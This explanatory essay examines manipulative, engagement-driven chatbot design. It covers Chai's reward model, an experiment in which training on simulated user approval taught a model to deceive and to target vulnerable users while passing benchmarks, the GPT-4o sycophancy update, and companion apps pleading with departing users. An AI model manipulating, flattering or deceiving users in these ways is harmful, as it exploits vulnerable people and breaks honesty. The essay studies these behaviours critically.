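# The ethics of manipulative design in AI systems: autonomy, wellbeing and valuable activity

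## What the argument claims and where it came from

Manipulative design in AI systems is the practice of building or training a product, usually a chatbot, so that it influences its users by means other than honest persuasion or force. The clearest examples are companion apps, chatbots that companies sell as friends, partners or confidants. A user types something like "It's time for me to head out", and the app answers, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected replies like that one from publicly available apps and found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of the replies five of the apps gave to a goodbye.

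Such an app runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce likely continuations and can therefore converse on almost any subject. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also run on language models, and far more people use those for company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily, mostly with general-purpose products. Estimates depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) listed the purposes separately and found that 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4%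 for companionship.

### The argument in seven steps

Critics of these products usually press one or two complaints at a time. Put together, the complaints make an argument like this:

1. Companies design or train some AI systems to raise engagement, which means how much people use a product: minutes, messages, return visits.
2. Design and training of this kind find weak points in human desire (loneliness, say, or a taste for praise) and make use of them.
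3. The influence that results is manipulative.
4. It damages autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives by reasons and values they accept as their own.
5. It harms their wellbeing.
6. It displaces activities that are worth more to them.
7. Building such systems is therefore pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect that always counts even if something else outweighs it, and users have a claim to protection.

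The first two steps are claims about engineering and business. Many companion apps earn their money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, and De Freitas and colleagues point out that all of these bring in more the longer people stay. A company can try to keep people longer by writing instructions for how its chatbot should behave, or through training. Developers often train a chatbot to write replies that score well with a reward model, a second model that has learned to score replies, typically from people's ratings. If raters give high marks to flattery, the chatbot drifts towards flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or good advice.

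Step 2 depends heavily on the term "weak points", but wanting company is hardly a defect, and a good friend satisfies the same want. The argument must therefore distinguish meeting a desire from exploiting it, and the idea of manipulation is meant to supply that distinction.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons and leaving them to judge. Coercion means forcing them, typically by making the consequences of refusal so bad that no sensible person would refuse. If the companion app had answered the goodbye with a reminder the user had requested, such as "You asked me to remind you about tomorrow's interview," that would be rational persuasion. A threat to delete two years of saved conversations would be close to coercion. The actual plea is neither, and resembles one of the ten tactics listed at the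 start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), making a person feel guilty for their preferences. But plenty of harmless influence, such as dressing up for a date, is also neither rational persuasion nor coercion, so being neither can't be enough to make something manipulative.

Designers of websites and apps use a narrower term, "dark pattern", for a design feature that steers users towards what serves the company and against their own interests or intentions. A familiar example is the opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price". De Freitas and colleagues treat the pleading farewell as a conversational dark pattern, because it comes just after the user has said they intend to leave and works against that intention.

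### How far the steps depend on each other

Someone could reject one of the middle steps, such as the one about harm, and still accept the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Tonya is better off for it, and few people would condemn Irving. Yet an honest way of helping her would have been better still, and that remaining objection is what "pro tanto wrong" refers to. If the example works, manipulation can be wrong even when it does no harm, and a company could not clear itself merely by showing that its users are doing fine.

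A chatbot can also harm its user without manipulating them. Someone might enjoy talking to one so much that they stop sleeping properly, even if it never flatters or pleads with them and says goodnight when they do. A company that knew about this pattern and ignored it would still be at fault, though the wrong would be closer to selling an unsafe product than to manipulating someone's feelings.

At least two arguments lead to step 7, one from harm and one from manipulation, and they need different evidence. A finding that average wellbeing does not fall would weaken the argument from harm but barely affect the one from manipulation. A convincing philosophical case that pleading is only bad manners would mainly weaken the argument from manipulation. Autonomy is harder to assign to either argument because writers disagree about how manipulation affects it. Many think manipulation is wrong because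 it damages autonomy, which would nearly merge steps 3 and 4. Others, including the philosopher Sarah Buss, deny that a manipulated person has lost the power to choose.

Showing that displacement does harm poses a separate difficulty, because it requires both measuring whether AI use replaces another activity and judging whether that activity mattered more to the person. An hour with a chatbot is probably a loss if it replaces an hour with a sister, but not obviously one if it replaces an hour of half-watched television.

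The most useful evidence on harm comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets which version of a product. Later differences between the groups are then unlikely to come from differences in who chose which version. If a survey finds that users of companion apps are lonelier than other people, it is hard to tell whether the apps made them lonely or loneliness led them to the apps. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial with chatbots that varied in how strongly they encouraged users to bond with them. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, so the harm step can't simply be that chatbots are bad for people. Critics have to show that training and design for engagement make these products worse for people than they would otherwise be.

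### From advertising to the attention economy

Most of the argument is older than chatbots. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist Galbraith (1958) attacked the usual defence of ever-rising production, that it gives people what they want. He argued that this defence fails if production also creates the wants. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail each morning with a passion for silk shirts. If the demons simply turn up, it makes sense to applaud the effort to find him shirts. But if he has been cultivating the demons himself, and feeding them stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Hungry people don't need an advertisement to tell them they are hungry, Galbraith added, but he thought advertising put a whole economy in the position of the man who cultivates his demons.

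Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that if a desire is unimportant because it is not innate, then human culture as a whole is unimportant too (quoted in the Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect*). This seems right, since nobody is born wanting string quartets. It means that a company does no wrong merely by arousing a new desire in its customers, such as a desire for a chatbot's company. The objection has to be to how the company arouses the desire, or to what the desire does to the person afterwards. The extent of advertisers' power was also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 to argue that critics vastly overestimate it.

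By then a few researchers had begun to ask the same questions about computers. BJ Fogg, at Stanford, started studying computers as persuasive technologies in 1996 and called the subject "captology". Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. Persuasion in this sense requires intent, so a rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas does not persuade them. On Fogg's view machines have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only if the people who make, distribute or adopt it intend to change someone's attitudes or behaviour.

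Fogg was mostly hopeful, and many of the paper's examples are wholesome, such as a CD-ROM character who praises children for eating vegetables. But the paper also includes a short table of ethically doubtful products, starting with a computerised slot machine whose animation and narration make gambling more compelling. The manufacturer and the casino gain while the player loses money and time. Fogg asked designers to avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom, but put most faith in education, expecting that people who know the tactics will recognise them. That now looks optimistic, because a user who hears "I need you!" from an app may recognise the tactic and still stay to answer.

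*Addiction by Design* (Princeton University Press), based on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's fifteen years of field research in Las Vegas, shows that the concern about slot machines was justified. Schüll describes a trancelike state that players call the "machine zone", in which worries, other people and even the body fade from attention. Addicted players in the zone no longer play to win but to keep playing, and the industry designs its machines, floors and cash systems to maximize "time on device". Engagement was therefore a business target well before chatbots.

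In Michigan Public's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026), Schüll named four features of gambling machines that began to appear in phone apps in the early 2010s. People use them alone, so nobody else's behaviour cues them to stop. The supply never runs out. Feedback comes fast. The apps also tease users by offering something close to what they want, then something a little closer. The evidence for these features is uneven. For speed, Schüll reviewed the gambling industry's own research, which found that faster players play for longer. The account of teasing comes from a psychiatrist, Jonathan Morrow, who says that apps rarely or never deliver what the user is after, but the article offers no measurements to support this. The comparison with gambling has also been made in court, where a lawyer in California accused Meta and Google of building "digital casinos".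 Two cases have ended in verdicts against social media companies for harming children. Meta and Google are appealing and dispute that their products are addictive.

Not everyone who noticed the resemblance meant it as a criticism. Nir Eyal's book *Hooked* taught start-ups how to build habits, and *The Hooked Model*, a summary of its method on Eyal's site Nir and Far, describes how companies "manufacture desire". The method is a loop in which a trigger, such as a notification, prompts an action, such as opening the app, and the action brings a variable reward. As Eyal illustrates it, nobody keeps opening the fridge to see the light come on, but they would if a different treat appeared each time. Then the user invests something, such as a saved picture or a stated preference, which makes the next round more attractive. After enough rounds, a feeling prompts the action without a notification.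 At a talk reported by Singapore Management University, Eyal listed boredom, loneliness, fatigue, stress and anxiety as such feelings. His frank account strongly supports step 2 of the argument, although he also warns that habits "used to exploit" become wasteful addictions and says companies should use the method to improve people's lives.

Tristan Harris drew the opposite lesson from similar training. Harris had studied at Fogg's Stanford lab and then worked at Google as a design ethicist, and in 2019 testified to the Senate Commerce Committee about what Harris called the attention economy. Harris argued that attention is limited and companies that live on advertising always want more of it, so they compete in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". Telling users to show self-control, Harris said, ignores the imbalance between them and the thousand engineers on the other side of the screen.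 Harris proposed holding platforms to duties like those of therapists or lawyers, who also know things about people that could be used against them. Some of the testimony goes beyond its evidence. Harris blamed constant online visibility for a 170% rise in depressive symptoms among teenage girls between 2010 and 2017, but the rise alone does not show what caused it. Harris also predicted, however, that AI would make technology far better at working out what will manipulate people, and that prediction seems more convincing today than it may have in 2019.

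### What conversation adds

Feeds and notifications select from existing content. A recommendation system picks the next video for a particular viewer, but thousands of other people may be watching the same one. A chatbot writes each reply for one reader, based on what that reader has just typed and sometimes on months of earlier conversation. If someone mentions on Tuesday that their mother is ill, the chatbot can ask about her on Wednesday. A considerate friend would ask too, but the question is also a very effective way to bring the person back to the chatbot that day.

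Chatbots also differ from feeds in timing. People mostly leave a feed without announcing it, but some chatbot users say goodbye first, and the software can respond in the second or two before they go. Schüll's four features readily apply to chatbots too. The user is usually alone, the conversation has no fixed end, the answers come at once, and one of the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") is literally a tease.

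Chatbots can also appear to care about their users. Fogg wrote in 1998 that people respond to computers as social actors when the machines show emotions, play roles such as coach or pet, or follow social rules such as greeting, apologising and taking turns. A year earlier, he and Clifford Nass had published *Silicon Sycophants*, a study of computers that flatter. Computers at the time could give scripted compliments, but a present-day chatbot does everything on Fogg's list fluently and for hours. Its users bring to it the habits they have with people, including the feeling that it is rude to leave someone who is upset.

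Fogg's requirement that persuasion be intentional has held up less well. It suited products whose designers chose each technique, such as a slot machine's animations. A company that trains a chatbot for engagement chooses a goal, and the training determines which sentences achieve it. Fogg did allow that if an umbrella manufacturer could make it rain, the rain might count as persuasion. The company is in roughly the same position, except that it may not know in advance which techniques the training will produce.

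## How training for engagement can teach a system to manipulate

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of how the company got users to stay longer. The language model was small even for its time, and nobody would build a chatbot on it today. The method is still worth following step by step because nobody decides at any point what an engaging reply should say.

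### Chai's method

The team started from GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because they had found that ordinary conversation data made it bland. The measure of success they cared about most was retention, the share of users still using the app a given number of days after they started. But thirty-day retention takes thirty days to measure, so for quick tests they used mean conversation length, the number of messages users send divided by the number of sessions.

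The researchers next needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to label them is slow, and Chai already had 50 million partial conversations from its app. Under the simplest labelling rule, a reply was engaging if the user wrote back and unengaging otherwise. A stricter version required at least two more messages from the user. Both rules work without a labeller reading the reply, and both label a reply unengaging if the user got what they came for and left happy.

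From these labels the team trained a reward model to estimate, for any reply r,

R(r) = P(engaging | r, conversation so far)

which is the probability that a user who has had this conversation and now receives r will carry on. When someone uses the app, the chatbot drafts N replies, usually four in Chai's case. The reward model scores them and the app sends the one with the highest R. The chatbot itself stays exactly as it was, since all the work happens in the choice between drafts.

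Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. One draft reads, "Six minutes, then into cold water. Enjoy your breakfast!" Users have written back after about 30% of replies like that, so R is 0.30. A second draft adds a tip about salt and scores 0.35, and a third adds a joke and scores 0.40. The last draft gives the same six minutes, then adds, "Funny, I was just thinking about you. Can I tell you something?" It scores 0.65, so the app sends it. Its advice about eggs is no better than the others', but it scores higher because its question is hard to ignore. R doesn't measure whether the user was glad to have stayed.

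Even if hooks are rare in a chatbot's drafts, they can become common in the replies users see. Suppose the chatbot puts a hook in only 10% of its drafts, and a draft with a hook always beats a draft without one. With four drafts, the chance that at least one has a hook is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With sixteen drafts it is 81%, so most of the app's replies contain a hook even though the language model has learned nothing new.

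### What happened to Chai's users

Chai tested this on real users by comparing groups with and without the reward model. The reward model made conversations up to 70% longer. In the retention tests, which had at least 10,000 new users in each group, it raised retention by more than 30%. This increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 users would have stayed without the reward model, about 13 would stay with it. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

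Irvine and colleagues attribute the gain in retention to the longer conversations, but their thirty-day test doesn't quite fit that explanation. The test compared three reward models, two of which used the app's retry button, which lets a user ask for a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
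| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at improving retention. Users are roughly content with a reply they don't ask to replace, so a good part of the retention gain may have come from better replies. This counts in the companies' favour, since people do return to things because they are good.

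By contrast, a reward model trained to predict which replies would get the top star rating lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error. The replies users rated highest were apparently not the ones that kept them typing. However, 84% of all ratings were top marks, which leaves a reward model little to learn from.

These measurements don't show whether a winning reply was funny, useful or manipulative. The paper is also rough in places, with an "X" in place of a few figures. It does establish that selecting replies for engagement makes real people engage more. If manipulative replies are the most engaging, the same procedure will select them, but testing whether training finds such replies would take a different kind of experiment.

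### Training on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose developer had already trained it to behave safely. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the cycle. Unlike Chai's method, this changes the chatbot itself.

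The chatbot learned a harmful behavior in each of four kinds of conversation. It learned to encourage users who wanted to go back to drugs or violence and would approve of support. When a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through. It left out the drawbacks when users were wondering whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with political views however extreme. These behaviors emerged after only a few rounds of training, and they also emerged in models from another family, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the original.

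Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for talking them into a relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. The background notes described some as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest were independent people who rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else good advice.

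A chatbot that treats everyone alike loses approval from either vulnerable users or the rest, so it gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart and treating them differently. Conversations contain enough clues to do this, and the result held even when the notes did not call anybody gullible. This targeting also makes averages a poor safeguard. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with a user group that was 2% vulnerable scored no worse than the original model.

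Two obvious fixes helped less than one would hope. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful encouragement barely declined. The model's benchmark scores still improved, which is arguably worse than no effect because a developer would take the improvement as good news. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and instead began talking users out of the trip, asking one whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

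The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what the vulnerable ones would reward, so the experiment can't show how many such people exist or how they behave. In the conversations about trying something harmful, the simulated user always had a good experience afterwards, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The exchanges were one or two turns long, and attempts at longer ones made training unstable. The training target was approval, which is related to engagement but isn't the same thing. Even with these limits, the experiment supports the claim that if a small minority of users reward being manipulated, and training follows their feedback, the system can learn to target them, and it seems very likely that such a minority exists.

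### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder case affected real people in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and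 promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the test results and user feedback, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

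*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update. According to four employees, one version, known internally as HH, stood out in user trials because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure by then. Users' thumbs ratings therefore shaped the training, and return rates helped OpenAI decide which version to launch. This is the same best-of-N procedure that Chai used, applied to whole models instead of single replies.

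The version that OpenAI restored, which dated from March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too much so, but OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the flattering GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still talking to it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that its successor was cold.

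### Does sycophancy begin with users' preferences?

Two studies from late 2026 complicate the explanation that the experiment and the GPT-4o episode suggest, which is that chatbots flatter because people like flattery and companies train on what people like. Both studies use copies of models that a few developers publish from each stage of training. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example questions with good answers, and finally use preference training to push it towards answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate higher.

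Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage in three small open models. Their three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the advice test, the large increase came earlier, from 41–53% after pretraining to roughly 75–84% after fine-tuning.

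This is good evidence that preference training doesn't create most sycophancy in these models, but weaker evidence that users' preferences don't contribute to it. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so users' tastes may have influenced these models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. By comparing the models' internal activity, they also found that the preferred answers leaned more towards sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three model families.

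Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 30 open models across 741 saved stages of training. They supplied the model's first answer, such as a verdict that it was wrong to put peanuts in an allergic friend's cookies. They then measured how much more likely the model was to drop that verdict after a simulated user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most of the 30 models already showed this tendency to give way before fine-tuning and preference training began. In one model, the tendency more than doubled late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding examples of instructions to the data. Later training raised or lowered the average, usually by a modest amount.

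The pattern of which questions a model gives way on, however, formed late in training. In the models where Huang and Cai could compare different training routes from the same starting point, they could predict little about where the finished model would yield from the pretrained model, but nearly everything from the copy saved after preference training. On the peanut question, disagreement raised one model's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, while another model built on the same pretrained model went only from 49% to 60%. Two chatbots with similar averages can therefore have different weak spots, which recalls the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

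Neither study tested training on engagement. The open models learned from prepared datasets, not from whether millions of users wrote back, and giving way in an argument is very different from pleading with someone to stay. So the results don't contradict Chai's, and they don't explain away the change in the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI attributes to new training on top of an existing pretrained model. They do mean that a chatbot that flatters its users wasn't necessarily trained for engagement, because it might well have flattered them anyway.

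### Three causes that produce the same sentence

Suppose a chatbot tells a user who is leaving that it will be lonely without them. The same message could have several causes. The company may have instructed the chatbot to discourage goodbyes, or chosen engagement as a goal knowing that this was likely to lead to manipulation. It may have trained on something that seemed to measure helpfulness, such as thumbs-up ratings, and ended up with a chatbot that seeks high ratings. Or the chatbot may be repeating the flattery, guilt and cliffhangers that are common in human writing. Chai, for example, fine-tuned on novels, whose authors try hard to keep people reading.

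Usually the causes work together. A model learns flattery from human text, training on a badly chosen target increases it, and the company sees the results and decides whether to launch. Because of that last decision, a company's claim that it didn't intend the result gets weaker with time. OpenAI probably did not intend HH to be sycophantic, but it launched HH after its own testers had expressed doubts, and then went back to a version that Altman agreed was also too sycophantic. Even habits learned from text are partly a company's doing. Yang and colleagues point out that developers choose the fine-tuning data and tend to gain from the extra engagement, while users bear the risks. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but a company can be responsible for a foreseeable result it didn't want.

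These causes call for different remedies. Developers can delete an instruction in a minute, but to replace a bad target they have to work out a better one. For habits that come from text, they would have to change the training data or train against the habit directly, because removing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would leave much of the problem in place.

### What advertising and subscriptions reward

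When a chatbot carries advertising, more use brings in more money fairly directly. OpenAI planned to put ChatGPT's first ads at the bottom of answers, so each additional answer is another possible place for an ad. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. A company that deliberately added hooks to keep people chatting would earn from them almost immediately. If the hooks came from a badly chosen training target instead, revenue would rise along with the test results, and the company would have little reason to look for a problem. If the chatbot had merely picked up the hooks from novels, removing them would still reduce revenue.

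A subscriber pays the same each month whether they send ten messages or a thousand, and the thousand cost the company more to answer. Subscriptions therefore reward the company for keeping subscribers, not directly for long conversations. The company earns the same whether a user stays because the chatbot is excellent at spreadsheets or because leaving would feel like abandoning a friend. Under this model, instructions that build attachment would be profitable even if they shortened conversations, as would a training target that favours warmth over candour. The company would also have a financial reason to keep inherited flattery as long as it helps renewals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was still struggling with subscribers who leave.

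OpenAI faced this pressure in late 2025, after it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which experts considered safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that making a chatbot less flattering can hurt business and that OpenAI noticed, though it doesn't show that anyone there asked for flattery.

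### What is known about companies' present targets

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and promised that ads would not influence answers and that its higher-priced plans would stay ad-free. The statement about time spent doesn't cover return visits or daily users, which were what the trials of HH and the October memo were about. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson told the Times that the company looks at whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Chai's retry-button result gives this some support, but a return visit alone doesn't show whether people find a chatbot useful or feel unable to leave it.

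Altman was blunter about advertising in 2024, when he said that ads "fundamentally misalign" a user's incentives with the company's and called them a last resort (Tubefilter, 2026). By the end of August 2026, ads were earning OpenAI $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives their reach in October as 89 countries. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and sales to businesses, so it depends less on attention than a social network does. But a growing part of its income now depends on how often people use the free and cheapest versions.

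In an essay reprinted by DT Next, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig argued that the company's principles may already be eroding, as Facebook's did under pressure from advertising. She cited reports that OpenAI optimises for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. The reported focus on daily users fits the Times investigation. The link to flattery is a guess, and OpenAI says the flattery in the April update was a mistake.

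Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI describes its reward signals only in general terms and doesn't publish how much each one counts. For companion apps, Chai's 2023 paper remains the most detailed account, but it can't show what Chai or its competitors do now. Courts may learn more, because eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and the research on open models makes that inference weaker than it looks. Internal documents showing what the company measured, and what it did when those measurements changed, would be much better evidence than the flattery itself.

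## How chatbots keep people talking

When a company selects its chatbot's replies for engagement, the chatbot will produce more of the replies that people find hard to leave unanswered. Several groups of researchers have collected such replies and sorted them into types. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written for the US civil-liberties organisation the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven, drawn from earlier research and 482 reported incidents.

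Both lists include practices such as collecting personal data, which may be wrong but don't necessarily keep people talking. The techniques that do keep people talking mostly appeal to ordinary desires to have company, win approval, hear what someone was about to say, and avoid being rude or unkind. The best evidence comes from the moment when a user says they want to stop.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

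De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, users did so between 11.5% and 23.2% of the time. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. The users who say goodbye therefore tend to be the most engaged.

For their audit, the researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps and coded the replies by hand. The share of manipulative replies was 59.0% on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across those five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

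The paper overstates this slightly. Its abstract calls the farewells "real", though no real user sent them, and its closing discussion describes 37.4% as "nearly half". But the replies did come from the live apps after only four exchanges, so a user doesn't need a long history with a companion to get one.

The differences between apps are more informative than the average. Chai's low figure is surprising because the company trained a reward model to predict whether users would write back. Perhaps its training favours hooks earlier in the conversation, or replies that are simply fun. On Character.ai, users write the characters, so a jealous reply may come from a character that was meant to be jealous, though the company still chose to display that character. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But it also had no premium add-ons to sell, and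 one such app isn't enough to tell whether its purpose or its business model made the difference.

De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 people to test whether these replies work. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent one of three prepared goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

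| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time in the chat afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day (neutral) | – | 15.9 seconds | 0.23 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 15.5% | 97.8 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 13.4% | 63.3 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 19.8% | 55.1 seconds | 1.46 |
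| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43.1 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 21.1% | 41.7 seconds | 0.93 |

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral one. But the apps' most common tactic, telling users that they are leaving too soon, was one of the least effective, while the most effective tactic made up less than a sixth of the manipulative replies. If the companies had carefully tuned their goodbyes for engagement, we would expect the more effective tactics to be more common. This weakly suggests that many of the manipulative replies come from imitating human writing rather than from a deliberate search for what works.

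### Curiosity

The promise of "one more thing" added about 82 seconds and a little over three messages. Ratios make the effect sound bigger because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost nothing afterwards, but it's still a lot for one sentence that contains no information. The researchers read a sample of the conversations that continued after this line and found that every participant had shown curiosity, often with a reply like "Sure what is it?"

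Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and the researchers tested which feelings could statistically account for the extra engagement. Curiosity could account for it after the "one more thing" line, but enjoyment couldn't after any of the lines. The researchers measured enjoyment by asking whether it seemed fun or pleasant to continue, so they were measuring expected enjoyment.

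A second experiment, with 1,160 adults recruited to represent the US population, confirmed this. After a 15-minute chat, the hook raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57. The hook worked just as well after a five-minute chat, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship.

Friends also say "one more thing", and people don't mind if it is worth hearing. In one message from the apps, the companion offered to show the user a selfie it had supposedly taken that day. It had taken no selfie, so the message relied on a small falsehood as well as on curiosity. The experiments measured how long people stayed but didn't test whether they were glad to have heard the rest.

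General-purpose assistants use a milder version of the same hook when they end an answer by offering a further step. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Michal Luria, who co-wrote the Center for Democracy & Technology report, compared these offers to social media's infinite scroll. The comparison is only partly fair. An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list may save the user some typing, and they can see what they would get. An assistant that hints at a surprising fact about the recipe and waits for the user to ask is much closer to Jessie.

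### Politeness, guilt and anger

The four other lines kept people between 26 and 47 seconds longer than the neutral farewell did. To see how people spent that time, De Freitas and colleagues coded 250 conversations, 50 for each manipulative line, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. The participant said again that they wanted to leave in 75.4% of these conversations, so a good part of the measured engagement was people repeating their goodbyes.

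Across the five lines, 42.8% of the participants who continued replied politely, as did 54.2% of those Jessie had told that it needed them. When Jessie went on to say that it feared being left alone, one participant answered, "You have been more than enough." Another, replying to a message in which Jessie grabbed their arm, offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Someone else wrote, after Jessie said it needed them, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", and about a third of those who wrote back after the arm-grab reacted negatively.

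In the statistical analysis, anger explained some of the extra messages and words that followed pleading, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people wrote a quick objection and left. Guilt explained none of the effect. Jessie was a poor test of guilt, however, because guilt usually depends on closeness and participants had known this companion for only fifteen minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond very differently.

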